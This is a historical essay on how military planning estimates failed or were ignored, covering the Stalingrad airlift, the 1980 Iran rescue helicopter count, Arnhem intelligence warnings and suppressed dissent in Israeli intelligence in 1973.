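| | American estimate | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| German divisions at the start | 195 | 141 |
| Tanks in an armoured division | 430 | 210 |
| Ammunition used per day, first half of August (short tons) | 66,000 | 8,200 |
| Fuel needed per day, late September (short tons) | 6,500 | 11,100 |
| Supply trains per day reaching the main bases | 275 | 59 in September |

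The analysts' totals were four to five times too high, but their conclusion was about right. They found only temporary and local shortages in 1941, and expected that the winter might delay or weaken the next offensives. They had overstated the German army's needs and the railways' capacity by similar factors, so the comparison between the two was still roughly correct. This was partly luck, but the analysts also knew that the Germans had advanced, so they would probably have doubted an estimate of railway capacity far below their inflated figure for consumption.

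The American analysts used a far more elaborate method than Wagner and had no stake in the German plan, but Wagner had figures from his own depots and his answer was more useful. The American estimate also shows how careful arithmetic can lead to a badly wrong conclusion when an input is bad. The analysts counted 1,000 crews of 30 men, calculated that these could convert 25,000 km of Soviet track to the German gauge in twenty days, and concluded that the difference in gauge had caused no delay.

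### The Stalingrad airlift

In November 1942 Soviet armies surrounded the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad. Hitler could let it break out or keep it there and supply it by air. Anyone with a few figures could check the second option:

aircraft needed = tons per day ÷ (load × trips per day × share of aircraft fit to fly).

According to the web history *The Stalingrad Airlift*, the army asked for at least 300 tons a day but needed 500. The standard transport, the Ju 52, carried two tons, so delivering 300 tons would take about 150 landings. According to *Facts of the Stalingrad airlift*, another page on the same site, only 30 to 40 percent of the aircraft were serviceable, and each could make one or perhaps two trips a day. At one trip a day, 300 tons would require a fleet of 375 to 500 aircraft, and 500 tons would require 625 to 833. Two trips would halve these numbers, and each day of bad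 weather would raise them. Wolfram von Richthofen, who commanded the air fleet in the area, had 295 transports, and on 25 November he could spare 30 of them for Stalingrad.

Richthofen saw this at once and said there was "no hope" of supplying 250,000 men in such weather. *Map of the Stalingrad airlift*, which draws on a book by the historian Joel Hayward, reports that the air commanders, the commanders of the Sixth Army and Kurt Zeitzler, Halder's successor as army chief of staff, all opposed the airlift and recommended a breakout. The air commanders knew how many aircraft worked and how winter affected them, while the surrounded generals knew how much food and ammunition their troops used. Because these men drew on different knowledge, their agreement gave Hitler strong evidence that the objection was sound.

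In *Stopped at Stalingrad* (1998), Hayward describes how Hans Jeschonnek, the air force's chief of staff, assured Hitler that the Stalingrad airlift could work. Jeschonnek had relied on "1,000-kilogram" supply containers, but he then learned that they hung in the place of a 1,000-kilogram bomb and held only about two-thirds of that weight. On Hayward's account, Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, forbade him to tell Hitler. Göring also gave his own promise, and HistoryNet quotes him explaining afterwards that he "could do nothing but agree", since otherwise he and the air force would have been blamed for losing the army.

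The promise was easier to believe because earlier that year German aircraft had supplied about 100,000 surrounded men at Demyansk, farther north, with roughly 300 tons a day. Hitler's staff again ordered 300 tons a day, but at the Demyansk rate per man, 250,000 men would need 750. HistoryNet puts the Sixth Army's daily consumption before the encirclement at 750 tons or more.

Estimates of the need varied even more widely. According to the CIA's review, Paulus, by then the Sixth Army's commander, asked for 700 tons a day and said he would need 1,500 once his stores ran out. The airlift fell short of all these figures. According to *The German War Machine* (2014), deliveries rarely passed 150 tons a day, even by the possibly optimistic count of Martin Fiebig, who ran the operation. In mid-December, with a breakout still under discussion, Paulus said he needed 1,800 tons of rations and 4,000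 tons of fuel, according to Military History Now's *The Stalingrad Airlift* (2022). Delivering those supplies at 150 tons a day would have taken 39 days. The army surrendered at the start of February 1943, and Hayward's *Stalingrad* puts the number of prisoners at 108,000.

The estimate was correct, several people had made it independently, and it reached Hitler, who made the decision. More staff analysis would have added nothing, because the opponents had no way to make Göring show his calculations. Zeitzler wrote after the war that he had asked Göring in front of Hitler whether he knew how many tons a day the army needed, and that Göring answered that his staff officers did. Zeitzler had every reason to remember himself as the one who was right, but if his account is accurate, Hitler accepted a promise from a man who did not know the figure.

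### Eight helicopters for Iran

On 24 April 1980, eight American RH-53D helicopters left the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* to help rescue the hostages held at the US embassy in Tehran. They were to fly nearly 600 nautical miles at night to a patch of desert called Desert One, refuel from C-130 transport aircraft and carry the rescue force onward. The commander needed at least six working helicopters there. One crew landed after a warning about a rotor blade and abandoned their helicopter. A second helicopter turned back when its instruments failed in a cloud of dust, and a third reached Desert One with a broken hydraulic pump. With five left, the commander called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a C-130 and eight men died.

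Six senior officers who had not taken part, led by Admiral James Holloway, then reviewed the planning. Their findings are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), usually called the Holloway report.

The planners raised the number of helicopters from four to six, then seven, then eight as the rescue force grew. They based this estimate on the judgement of experienced pilots and on an analysis of 18 months of breakdowns across the RH-53D fleet, which seemed to support eight. Holloway's officers re-examined the reliability data and concluded that a planner free of other constraints would have wanted at least ten. They put the number at 11 in the most likely case and at up to 12 using peacetime data. In an annex to the declassified version of the Joint Chiefs of Staff report, they wrote that the planners and the Joint Chiefs "were led to believe" the risk of mechanical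 failure was lower than it was.

A simplified calculation with invented rates shows how much depended on that belief. If each helicopter has the same chance of arriving fit and breakdowns are independent, the chance that at least six arrive fit is as follows:

| Chance for each helicopter | 8 sent | 10 sent | 12 sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 97% | 99.6% |
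| 70% | 55% | 85% | 96% |

A planner who believes each helicopter is 90 percent reliable sees little reason to send more than eight. If the true figure is 80 percent, he has accepted a one-in-five chance of having to abandon the mission in the desert, and two more helicopters would have cut that to about one in thirty. The calculation takes minutes, but finding someone who doubts the 90 percent estimate is harder.

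Nobody outside the planning group had the job of reviewing the plan. Early on, the planners considered having a small panel of experienced people review it but decided against this, to keep the number of people who knew about the plan as low as possible. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff report, the planners in effect reviewed their own work. The four service chiefs and their chairman approved the plan without the staffs that normally examine such proposals for them. They heard it in oral briefings, and as far as Holloway's officers could discover, nobody issued a final written version for them to study alone.

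William Odom, an Army general on the National Security Council staff, attended one of these briefings. In *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*, a memorandum to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, he recalled wondering how the chiefs "could know what they pretended to know about feasibilities". He wrote that no truly competent air staff had examined the number of helicopters. He blamed the temporary chain of command and the rivalry between the services more bluntly than Holloway's officers had. He also accepted some of the blame, because he had encouraged Brzezinski's confidence after seeing too little of the rehearsals and the staff. He had no figures of his own and does not mention raising an objection.

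### Information that never reached the crews

More helicopters would have given less protection against the dust, since all of them had to fly through it. The task force's weather team had expected dust. The planners had information on it by December 1979, and the weather annex eventually included a table showing how often dust occurred in the air by place and month. The pilots said nobody had told them. For secrecy, the weather officers had no direct contact with the crews. An intelligence officer carried the forecasts to the training sites, and the crews could not question the men who had made them.

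The pilot who turned back with failed instruments was flying what would have been the sixth working helicopter, and he was about 25 minutes from clear air. He said later that he would probably have gone on if he had known that the dust ended and the weather at Desert One was good. The crew of the lead C-130 knew this, but the helicopters were flying under radio silence.

The blade warning comes on when a hollow rotor blade loses gas pressure, which may be due to a crack or only a leaking valve. By the end of 1979, the RH-53D had flown 38,216 hours without inspectors ever finding a cracked blade. The manufacturer had calculated in 1974 that a cracked blade of that type would last about 27 hours at 120 knots, roughly the speed of the flight to Desert One. The crew followed normal procedure and abandoned the helicopter two hours after take-off. They had met such warnings in training, and Holloway's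 officers thought a regular squadron staff might have looked into the history beforehand.

The dust table and the blade statistics do not fit neatly among wrong, overruled and missing estimates, because somebody had them but they did not reach the men who needed them.

Holloway's officers thought a full dress rehearsal would probably have revealed the confusion that arose at Desert One. In mid-April the task force had tested refuelling in the American desert with two C-130s and four helicopters. At Desert One there were more aircraft than anyone had practised with, it was dark, and the engines were so loud that people could hardly hear one another. Some helicopter pilots did not recognise the men giving orders. The officers also thought that fixing this confusion would not have saved the mission, which was already short of helicopters.

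The same secrecy explains most of these gaps. The planners had good reason for it, since surprise was essential, and the force did reach Iran undetected. Holloway's officers called secrecy their most controversial issue and admitted that they judged it with hindsight. They found the decision to go ahead justified and doubted that any of their alternatives could have guaranteed success, but they believed that the task force could have taken most of the extra precautions without giving itself away. The *Editorial Note* on the report, from the Office of the Historian, gives this as one of the report's two general conclusions. *Nimitz* had room for more helicopters, crews were available, and Desert One had fuel for at least ten helicopters. A few cleared reviewers would have added some risk of a leak, but without them nobody had to defend the figure of eight to someone who had not helped to choose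 it.

### Fire support in Operation Anaconda

In March 2002 American troops entered the Shah-i-Kot valley in eastern Afghanistan to trap Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters. The planners expected a few hundred fighters, mostly in villages on the valley floor. The troops met a larger force, much of it dug in on the ridges. The Americans had brought mortars but no howitzers, and enemy fire damaged most of their attack helicopters on the first day. They then depended on aircraft for heavy fire.

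*Air Power Against Terror* (2005), Benjamin Lambeth's history written at the RAND Corporation for the US Air Force, reports that senior officers at the headquarters running the air war learned the details of the plan only days before the operation began. They had little time to work out how many aircraft could safely attack at once in a valley less than ten kilometres long, who would direct them, or where tankers would refuel them. A supply officer shown a plan the night before an advance would have similarly little time to check it.

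The generals disagreed afterwards about who was to blame. Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded the operation, complained in a 2002 interview with *Field Artillery* magazine that aircraft had often been too slow to hit targets that appeared briefly. Air Force officers replied that he had planned a ground battle without them and left his own artillery behind. Army officers pointed to limits on troop numbers in the country and to how little helicopters can lift at that altitude. They added that Air Force liaison officers in Afghanistan had known of the plan earlier. Both sides had a reputation to protect, and most published accounts come from people close to one service or the other.

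The disagreement makes the case hard to classify. If the liaison officers could speak for the air headquarters, there was an air estimate but it was too optimistic; otherwise, the estimate that mattered was missing until the last week. Either way, the planners chose weapons to match their estimate of the enemy. Mortars and a few attack helicopters were a reasonable force against a few hundred men in villages, so a fire-support officer who accepted that estimate could have checked his numbers correctly and still approved the plan.

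### Secrecy in Russia's plan for 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 involved far more people than the Iran rescue, but its planners kept it almost as secret within their own army. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and two colleagues studied it in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London. They found that the plan allowed about ten days for the main fighting and had no alternative if moving fast did not work. Even deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff learned of the invasion only days before it began, and the invading units got their orders only hours before.

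Officers who do not know that an invasion is coming cannot estimate how much fuel it will take, and a regiment's supply officer who thinks he is on an exercise will load supplies for one. Zabrodskyi is a Ukrainian general and the study drew on Ukrainian military data, so its account of decisions in Moscow is partly an adversary's reconstruction. Still, it matches what journalists saw in the first weeks, when Russian columns stood on the roads short of fuel and food.

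Secrecy did not give the Russian planners surprise, since American officials had been warning publicly of an invasion for weeks. The planners hid the invasion more successfully from their own staff than from Washington. The Iran planners gave up outside review for the sake of secrecy, but they did achieve an undetected flight.

### What a faster calculation would have changed

Sorting the estimates by how they failed gives automated calculation a smaller role than the number of disasters might suggest.

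| Estimate | How it failed | Would automated calculation have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| German supply limits, 1941 | Right, but planners set it aside | Very little |
| Soviet strength, 1940–41 | Wrong, and two plans shared it | No, without another source |
| Stalingrad tonnage, 1942 | Right, but Hitler overruled it | Very little |
| Number of helicopters, 1980 | Wrong, with no outside check | Yes, if someone had tested worse breakdown rates |
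| Dust and blade warnings, 1980 | Known to some, but not to the crews | Yes, if it could search all the files |
| Air support for Anaconda, 2002 | Late or too hopeful | Partly, but the enemy's numbers were wrong too |
| Supply of the invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Largely missing below the top | Only if planners had shared the plan with it |

Air officers, weather forecasters and Russian supply staffs could have made the missing estimates, but secrecy kept them from doing the work or passing it on. Software on a secure computer has one advantage here, because planners can use it without telling more people about the plan. With such software, the planners in 1980 could have recalculated the helicopter numbers for several breakdown rates, searched the weather annex for hazards on the route and listed every warning light that had interrupted a training flight.

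However, it would have started from the planners' own files. Those might have been enough for the helicopter estimate, since Holloway's officers arrived at 10, 11 and 12 helicopters largely from existing records, but not in 1941, when the German staff's only figure for Soviet strength was wrong.

Using software to check plans might also weaken the case for outside review. Major General James Vaught, who commanded the rescue task force, knew that his plan had no independent review and tried to compensate by testing each part he could in exercises. A commander who can show that software has already checked the plan may feel less need to test it, and will find it easier to refuse outsiders who ask to see it.

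## Warnings about two airborne plans of 1944: Normandy and Arnhem

In 1944 Allied commanders heard several warnings about two large airborne landings, in Normandy in June and around Arnhem, in the Netherlands, in September. They acted on one warning about Normandy and overruled another, and both decisions proved right. A warning about Arnhem led them to triple the airborne force, but they gradually stopped believing the warning.

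Airborne troops land by parachute or glider behind the enemy's front. They carry light weapons, have few vehicles and must hold their ground until other forces reach them, so their commanders need to know which enemy units are within a few hours' drive.

### A German division in the drop zone

Utah, the westernmost of the five Normandy beaches, lay on the Cotentin peninsula, which the Allies wanted for the port of Cherbourg near its tip. Behind the beach was a flooded strip about two miles wide, and only four narrow causeways crossed it. A few Germans on the causeways could have held up a division, so the planners wanted the American 101st Airborne Division to seize the causeways before the infantry came ashore. The 82nd Airborne was to land farther west, near Saint-Sauveur-le-Vicomte, and stop the Germans from sending reinforcements across the dry ground on the far side of the peninsula.

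Late in May, Allied intelligence reported that the German 91st Division had moved into the peninsula. According to Airborne Museum's *May 28 1944*, the Americans changed their objectives on 28 May, nine days before the invasion. The division had been there since early May, so the Americans had kept preparing the old drop for about three weeks after it arrived.

Planners first suggested landing both American divisions between the beaches and the Merderet and Douve rivers, where they could defend themselves more easily, but the area looked too small for two divisions. In the end, the 82nd was to drop on both sides of the Merderet, with two of its regiments on the west bank to hold a bridgehead for a later advance. The 101st gave up one of its drop zones.

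This warning was easy to accept because it was about a particular unit in a particular place, and the staff could respond by moving the drop zones a few miles. The beaches, the date and the aircraft stayed the same. The Allies gave up their plan for an early block on the western side of the peninsula, but nobody had to concede that the landing itself was a mistake.

### Leigh-Mallory's forecast

Air Chief Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the Allied air forces for the invasion, thought the airborne plan for Normandy was a mistake. He had objected to its risks in April, and the planners had responded by moving most of the glider landings to dusk on the first day. He became more pessimistic after the German 91st Division arrived. On 29 May he told Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, that casualties were likely to exceed 50 percent and that the airborne troops would achieve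 too little for the infantry to count on their help in getting off Utah Beach.

He had some grounds for this. After the invasion of Sicily in 1943, the British air staff had concluded that transport aircraft should not fly over areas heavily defended by enemy or friendly guns, and that airborne troops should not land where they would meet immediate opposition. The Cotentin drop broke both rules. But the rules came from a single campaign, since the Allies had made no other large airborne landing.

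Eisenhower wrote after the war that he told Leigh-Mallory to put the objection in a letter, so that the record would protect Leigh-Mallory if he proved right, and then thought it over alone. He agreed that the risks were great but replied that the invasion needed the airborne landings. If he cancelled them, he would probably have to give up Utah Beach too, and with it the early capture of Cherbourg. The exchange was close to a formal nonconcurrence and a reply to it. Eisenhower did not claim that the forecast was wrong, and his reason for going ahead held even if it was right.

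The paratroopers landed badly scattered across the peninsula, with many killed or injured and much of their equipment lost, according to a U.S. Army account. But the air forces lost only about 20 of the roughly 820 transports that carried the American paratroopers. According to an August 1944 count, the two divisions had about 2,500 casualties among some 17,000 men on the first day, or 15 percent, including missing men, some of whom later turned up. The scattering also confused the German commanders. The American Battle Monuments Commission's *The Normandy Campaign* gives disruption by the airborne landings as one reason the infantry met weaker resistance at Utah than at Omaha Beach.

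Leigh-Mallory's forecast missed by a wide margin, though a single result cannot show that it was unreasonable. The planners had already moved the gliders and the drop zones when he made it, so those changes do not explain the error. He later told Eisenhower that he had been wrong.

### From one division to three

By late August the German army in France was in full retreat. Piper (1997), in *Intelligence Planning for Airborne Operations*, quotes a summary of 26 August in which the intelligence staff at Eisenhower's headquarters, SHAEF, wrote that the end of the war was "almost within sight, almost within reach". By the time the first patrols neared Germany, Allied planners had considered eighteen more airborne operations and launched none, usually because ground troops were about to reach the objective first. *Operation MARKET-GARDEN*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, likens the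 waiting airborne troops to "coins burning holes in SHAEF's pocket".

Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, commander of 21st Army Group, the British and Canadian armies in the north, wanted to use airborne troops to cross the Rhine. Under his plan of 4 September, Comet, the British 1st Airborne Division would seize bridges over the Maas, the Waal and the Lower Rhine, the last at Arnhem. Lieutenant General Miles Dempsey's Second Army would then drive north to relieve the division.

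Montgomery's and Dempsey's headquarters, both in Belgium, directed most of the intelligence work for the plan. The airborne headquarters, still in England, received some decrypted German messages but often lacked the other information they needed to interpret them. *Arnhem* (Ritchie, 2024), the third edition of a study for the Royal Air Force, gives an almost day-by-day account of what each headquarters knew.

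On 5 September the British decrypted an order sending idle elements of the 9th and 10th SS Panzer Divisions to rest and refit in an area that included Arnhem. A message decrypted the next day put the 9th and the headquarters of II SS Panzer Corps, which controlled both divisions, in the Arnhem part of that area. Brigadier Edgar "Bill" Williams, Montgomery's head of intelligence, had two reasons to discount these messages. The divisions might not have carried out the order in such a disorderly retreat, and both were far below strength after Normandy. No record of his staff's first reaction survives in the files, but Ritchie infers from how the lower headquarters responded that the staff were sceptical at first.

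The staff of the 1st Airborne Division were more worried. On 6 September they expected to meet German troops equal in number to a division around Arnhem and Nijmegen. On the 7th they wrote that a broken panzer division was refitting north of Arnhem with about 50 tanks. Lieutenant General Frederick "Boy" Browning, who commanded the British Airborne Corps above them, gave the division's senior officers the same warning that day. On the 8th the staff wrote that there might be two such panzer divisions.

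Dempsey had doubts too. On 9 September his staff reported that fresh German units kept appearing, none as large as a division but all adding to the defences. He wrote in his diary that the enemy "appreciates the importance of the area Arnhem-Nijmegen", and he proposed crossing the Rhine farther south, at Wesel. Montgomery insisted on Arnhem. The British Chiefs of Staff supported him because an advance there could cut off the launch areas of the V-2 rockets, the first of which had hit London on 8 September. Montgomery and Dempsey kept the objective but enlarged the airborne force from one division to three.

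Eisenhower approved the new plan, Market Garden, on 10 September. Comet would have had the 1st Airborne cover all the crossings. Under Market Garden, the American 82nd and 101st Airborne Divisions would take the bridges farther south, leaving the whole of the 1st Airborne for Arnhem. The warning had therefore improved the plan a good deal. But Dempsey had wanted a different crossing, and his tanks would still have to travel more than sixty miles up one narrow road to reach the Arnhem bridge.

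### The summaries of 13 and 14 September

Evidence of the panzer corps kept growing. Between 11 and 13 September, the Allies received reports from the Dutch resistance that men of the 9th SS Panzer Division had moved into a barracks in Arnhem. Williams's staff considered this possible but uncertain, and maintained that the corps was too weak to be a serious threat. In a review of Antony Beevor's *The Battle of Arnhem*, CIA officer Leslie C. (2019) attributes their caution partly to the British belief that the Germans had penetrated the resistance.

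By this time Dempsey's staff had come to share Montgomery's view. The First Allied Airborne Army controlled all the airborne divisions, and its head of intelligence, Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Tasker, travelled to Belgium on 12 September. Officers there told him that many of the units once suspected of being near Arnhem had gone to the front. He reported "no direct evidence" that the area held much more than its known anti-aircraft guns.

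The summary that 1 Parachute Brigade circulated on the 13th did not yet reflect Tasker's news. The brigade was to capture the Arnhem bridge, and its staff warned of some 10,000 troops to the north, who might be "a battle-scarred Pz Div or two reforming". The next day the staff of the 1st Airborne Division, one level up, offered "a more optimistic estimate". Since the two estimates came from different staffs, the difference does not mean that anyone changed his mind overnight, but the senior staff's estimate was the last before the landing.

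The division's staff thought the barracks at Arnhem and nearby Ede were unlikely to contain fighting troops unless they were passing through. This contradicted the Dutch, who had seen soldiers move into the barracks. The staff reasoned that the German army was desperately short of men, so every man who could carry a weapon must be in the battle. "All sources agree", they wrote of the premise. It was a sensible premise, and German units were moving to the front.

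Brigadier Gerald Lathbury, who commanded 1 Parachute Brigade, told an official historian in 1954 that he had heard about the panzer corps at the first briefing for Comet and never again. "I certainly never considered it in my plan," he wrote. Yet his own brigade's intelligence summary had raised the possibility four days before the landing. Either he had forgotten it or a sentence in a summary was not enough to make him plan for the danger.

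One objection came from SHAEF, the headquarters above Montgomery. Its head of intelligence, Major General Kenneth Strong, reported that both SS divisions had gone to the Netherlands to refit. Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, got Eisenhower's permission to ask Montgomery in person for a second division at Arnhem, if necessary one of the American divisions due to land farther south. Smith said after the war that Montgomery "ridiculed the idea". Ritchie explains that Montgomery had already strengthened the plan once and thought that was enough. His earlier concession seems to have made him less willing to make another.

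The 82nd Airborne's intelligence officer had also learned from a captured document that the Germans were regrouping their scattered remnants with remarkable control, which a count of German divisions would not show. He thought the resulting battle groups could fight as well as before.

That was roughly what happened after the landing on 17 September. There were hardly any tanks near Arnhem that day, so the staffs who had expected few were right. But the SS divisions had experienced troops, armoured cars, half-tracks and plenty of ammunition, and they had trained to fight airborne landings. Around them German commanders assembled trainees, convalescents, sailors and airmen, some from units they had prepared in advance for this purpose. Most of the tanks came later, from Germany and other fronts. Max Hastings, reviewing Beevor's book in The New York Review of Books, puts British airborne losses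 at about 1,500 dead and 6,000 captured. On the 18th, Williams still thought the 9th SS could not be very formidable.

### Major Urquhart's photographs

The best-known warning about Arnhem came from Major Brian Urquhart, head of intelligence in Browning's corps. He told the journalist Cornelius Ryan in 1967 that he had shown Browning aerial photographs of German tanks near Arnhem. Browning seemed uninterested and wondered whether the tanks even worked. Urquhart's superiors soon relieved him of his duties, officially on medical grounds. Ryan told the story in *A Bridge Too Far* (1974), and the film made it famous.

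Urquhart's own accounts of how he got the photographs differ. In the interview, he said he had simply received them, and that they came from an aircraft whose main task was to look for V-2 launchers. In his 1987 memoirs, he said he had asked for the flight himself after noticing a reference to the panzer corps in a 21st Army Group report. He dated that report after the approval of Market Garden, but such reports had circulated during the planning for Comet, and Browning had helped to spread the warning.

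Ritchie also doubts Urquhart's description of the flight as a low-level search by a Spitfire from the airfield at Benson. The Spitfires there took low-level pictures with cameras that pointed forwards from the wings, so the pilot had to know where his target was and fly straight at it. In August the squadron had used them on fixed targets such as docks, a radar mast and a rocket site. A committee at Benson examined every request, and Ritchie thinks it would never have approved a low-level hunt for tanks in a forest. The squadron's only recorded low-level flights for the airborne forces were on 6 September, when it photographed the bridges.

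The tanks were real, though. Major Anthony Hibbert of the 1st Airborne also remembered Urquhart showing him pictures of them, and in 2014 a photograph of armoured vehicles near Arnhem turned up in a Dutch university's collection of RAF prints. It was one of 942 frames that Flight Lieutenant Brian Fuge took from high altitude around midday on 12 September 1944. The vehicles are on a track through the Deelerwoud, a forest a few miles north of the town, close to what were probably fuel dumps. Ritchie concludes that Urquhart had seen enlargements from this flight and later mistook them for low-level pictures.

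The vehicles include early, short-gunned versions of the German Panzer III and Panzer IV tanks. Panzer IIIs had left front-line service by then, and no record shows such early models fighting at Arnhem. Ritchie thinks they belonged to a training regiment of the Hermann Göring division, a Luftwaffe formation. The regiment had long trained in the area, and on 11 September it was ordered to send everything it had left to Eindhoven. Late in the afternoon of the 12th, another British aircraft flew over the same spot. The tanks had gone, and the fuel dumps had shrunk so much that they cast no shadow. On the 17th, American paratroopers met the same mixture of old tanks near Son, just north of Eindhoven. The tanks fled after Allied air attacks.

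This identification is only probable. Nobody has found the photo interpreters' report on Fuge's pictures, and no full list of the regiment's tanks in September survives. On 1 August the regiment had five Panzer IIIs and two Panzer IVs. But the models, place and dates are consistent, and no other known unit fits as well.

Urquhart feared that the 1st Airborne would land among Germans too strong for it. The decrypts and the Dutch reports gave him good evidence for this, and Arnhem was a garrison town whose barracks could hold about 5,000 men. The photograph added little, because an interpreter would expect to see old tanks on a training ground whether or not a panzer corps was refitting nearby.

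A calculation with invented numbers shows how little. Suppose an officer already thinks it 70 percent likely that the corps is near Arnhem. He would expect such a photograph 60 percent of the time if the corps is there and 50 percent of the time if it isn't. His odds go from 7 to 3 to

(7 × 0.6) to (3 × 0.5) = 4.2 to 1.5,

or about 74 percent. Now suppose the picture had shown modern Panther tanks, which he would expect only 5 percent of the time without the corps. The odds would have been 4.2 to 0.15, or about 97 percent.

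Browning's question about whether the tanks worked was therefore fair. A specialist could have correctly told Urquhart that the tanks were obsolete and came from a training unit, and, by that evening, that they had left. Their departure for the south even fitted the optimists' belief that the Germans were sending everything to the front. When an officer rests a sound warning on its most vivid piece of evidence, his superiors can easily reject the whole warning if that evidence is weak.

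### Where the historians differ

Hastings considers the photographs redundant because he thinks the decrypts had already proved beyond dispute that the SS divisions were close by. Ritchie is more cautious. The Allies decrypted nothing more that placed their corps at Arnhem after 6 September, so the staffs had an order, a reported location and Dutch reports that they only half trusted. Montgomery's memoirs support Hastings. Montgomery wrote that he had known the corps was refitting there but had wrongly supposed it could not fight effectively. Another photograph of tanks would hardly have corrected that misjudgment of the troops' quality.

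Beevor puts more of the blame on the operation itself. Leslie C. quotes him as calling it "a very bad plan right from the start and right from the top". Piper, a US Army intelligence officer, calls the intelligence failure a myth, although he agrees that the planners badly misjudged the enemy. Ritchie's timetable partly supports both men, because it shows that by 9 September an army commander knew enough to ask for a different crossing.

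Writers on Arnhem also disagree about a warning that the planners heeded. Aerial photographs showed a growing number of anti-aircraft guns around Arnhem and Nijmegen, and the planners chose landing areas several miles from the Arnhem bridge. The first parachutes opened at 1.40 p.m., and the first British troops reached the bridge at 8 p.m. Hastings and Leslie C. blame the choice of distant landing areas on the air commanders' fear of the guns. Ritchie replies that army interpreters had also counted the guns, and that the ditches in the fields south of the bridge would have wrecked the gliders. If the guns did determine the choice, the 1st Airborne lost most of its surprise because its planners took one specialist's warning seriously.

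### Several estimates from one headquarters

An officer in England who collected the papers on Arnhem in mid-September would have found several headquarters agreeing that the Germans there were weak. The agreement was worth little, but he would have had to ask where each headquarters got its information to see that.

| Estimate | What the staff concluded | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
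| 1st Airborne Division, 6–8 September | About a division's worth of Germans, perhaps with panzers | Almost all from headquarters on the continent |
| 21st Army Group, 12 September | The panzer corps was too weak to matter | Decrypts and Dutch reports, which Williams's staff judged for themselves |
| Tasker, 12 September | Little beyond the known anti-aircraft guns | 21st Army Group, Second Army and one of its corps |
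| 1st Airborne Division, 14 September | Fighting troops unlikely in the barracks | Largely what Tasker had learned in Belgium |
| SHAEF, by 16 September | The 9th SS, and probably the 10th, were refitting | Dutch reports and other intelligence, which Strong's staff judged for themselves |

Tasker seems to have done what a careful officer should by asking the people nearest the enemy. His report named three headquarters as sources. But Second Army had by then adopted 21st Army Group's view, and its corps answered to both, so he had heard the same opinion from all three. The division's staff then based their summary on what he had learned, which added no further support for that opinion because the summary would repeat any errors in it.

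The division's earlier caution had no firmer basis. Its staff had little information of their own, so their estimates followed the reports from the headquarters in Belgium. Those reports were alarming on 6 September, when the staff were right, and had become confident by the 14th, when they were wrong. Strong also used reports that Williams had seen, but he assessed them without sharing Montgomery's commitment to the plan, and his estimate led Smith to object.

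According to Beevor, the Dutch staff college had used the road from Nijmegen to Arnhem as an examination question and failed any candidate who proposed to advance straight up it. The planners did not consult the Dutch staff, and Montgomery would not listen when Prince Bernhard, the Dutch commander-in-chief, warned him that tanks could not leave the road. Major General Richard Gale, whose British division had dropped into Normandy, told Browning that he would have resigned rather than carry out the Arnhem plan. Browning asked him not to share his doubts in case they lowered morale. Stanisław Sosabowski, the Polish brigade's commander, interrupted a briefing to say, "But the Germans, General…the Germans!" After the battle, Browning had him removed from command.

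The airborne staffs could ask the squadrons in England for photographs, the one source they could direct themselves. The supply was limited because the hunt for V-2 launchers took up much of the squadrons' time, and cloud stopped all flights over the Netherlands on 7, 8, 14 and 15 September. The division's staff therefore could not check their new estimate from the air on the day they issued it or the day after. When an aircraft photographed the Deelerwoud again on the 16th, in poor light, the parking area was empty, and the landing began the next day.

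## Junior officers' objections: how often right, how often heard

An officer like Major Urquhart can know more about one part of the enemy's army than the general he advises, because following it is his whole job, while the general may give it five minutes a day. A captain who has watched the same brigade for a year notices when it brings up boats that it left behind last time, and one line in a summary won't convey why that bothers him. The captain also has less invested in the plan, which the general may have argued for in front of his superiors.

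The captain sees less of everything else, though, so a superior can always suppose that he would drop his objection if he knew more. Sometimes he would, but the missing information can also support the objection. On 25 September 1973 King Hussein of Jordan warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army was in position to attack. Nobody told Hagai Mann, the intelligence officer of Israel's Northern Command, which faced Syria, and the warning would have made him more worried.

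An officer who objects also risks more than he stands to gain. He usually has to send the objection through the officer it contradicts, who may also write his next evaluation. If he is wrong, people remember, and if he is right and the commander changes the plan, he can't prove that the original would have led to disaster. Hanauer and Connell (2024) add rank and sex to these obstacles in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study of Israel's surprise by Hamas in October 2023. They wrote it for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government. They blame a rigid hierarchy in Israeli military intelligence for stifling dissent, especially from the women who watched the border and analysed what they saw. They had to rely heavily on press reports because no independent Israeli commission had examined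 the failure.

### Two papers from Southern Command, 1973

On 1 October 1973 Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, gave his superior a paper about the Egyptian army, which was holding a large exercise across the Suez Canal. He argued that the way its troops were deployed looked like preparation for war. On 3 October he wrote a second paper, which listed facts suggesting that the exercise was a cover for an attack.

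Lieutenant Colonel David Gedaliah, the command's chief intelligence officer, circulated neither paper and left their argument out of the command's own intelligence report. Like the leaders of Aman, the military intelligence directorate, he held to the Concept, the belief that Egypt was not yet ready for war. Egypt and Syria attacked on the afternoon of 6 October. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Aman, said he learned of the papers only months later, while a commission led by Supreme Court president Shimon Agranat was investigating the war.

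Gedaliah's choice was less strange than it now looks. Egypt had exercised along the canal before without attacking, and the false alarm in May was only months old. Aman had most of the facts in Siman-Tov's papers but not his interpretation of them, and Gedaliah had no way to know that this lieutenant's interpretation was better than that of the specialists in Tel Aviv.

Most of the specialists had come to share the lieutenant's view. On 5 October, about a day before the attack, Aman sent out a review with a long list of warning signs. Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist who has studied the war for decades, found that by then five of Aman's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war certain or highly likely. The review's recipients did not know this. They read in paragraph 40 that "the probability that they intend to resume fighting is low", and took it for the analysts' agreed opinion.

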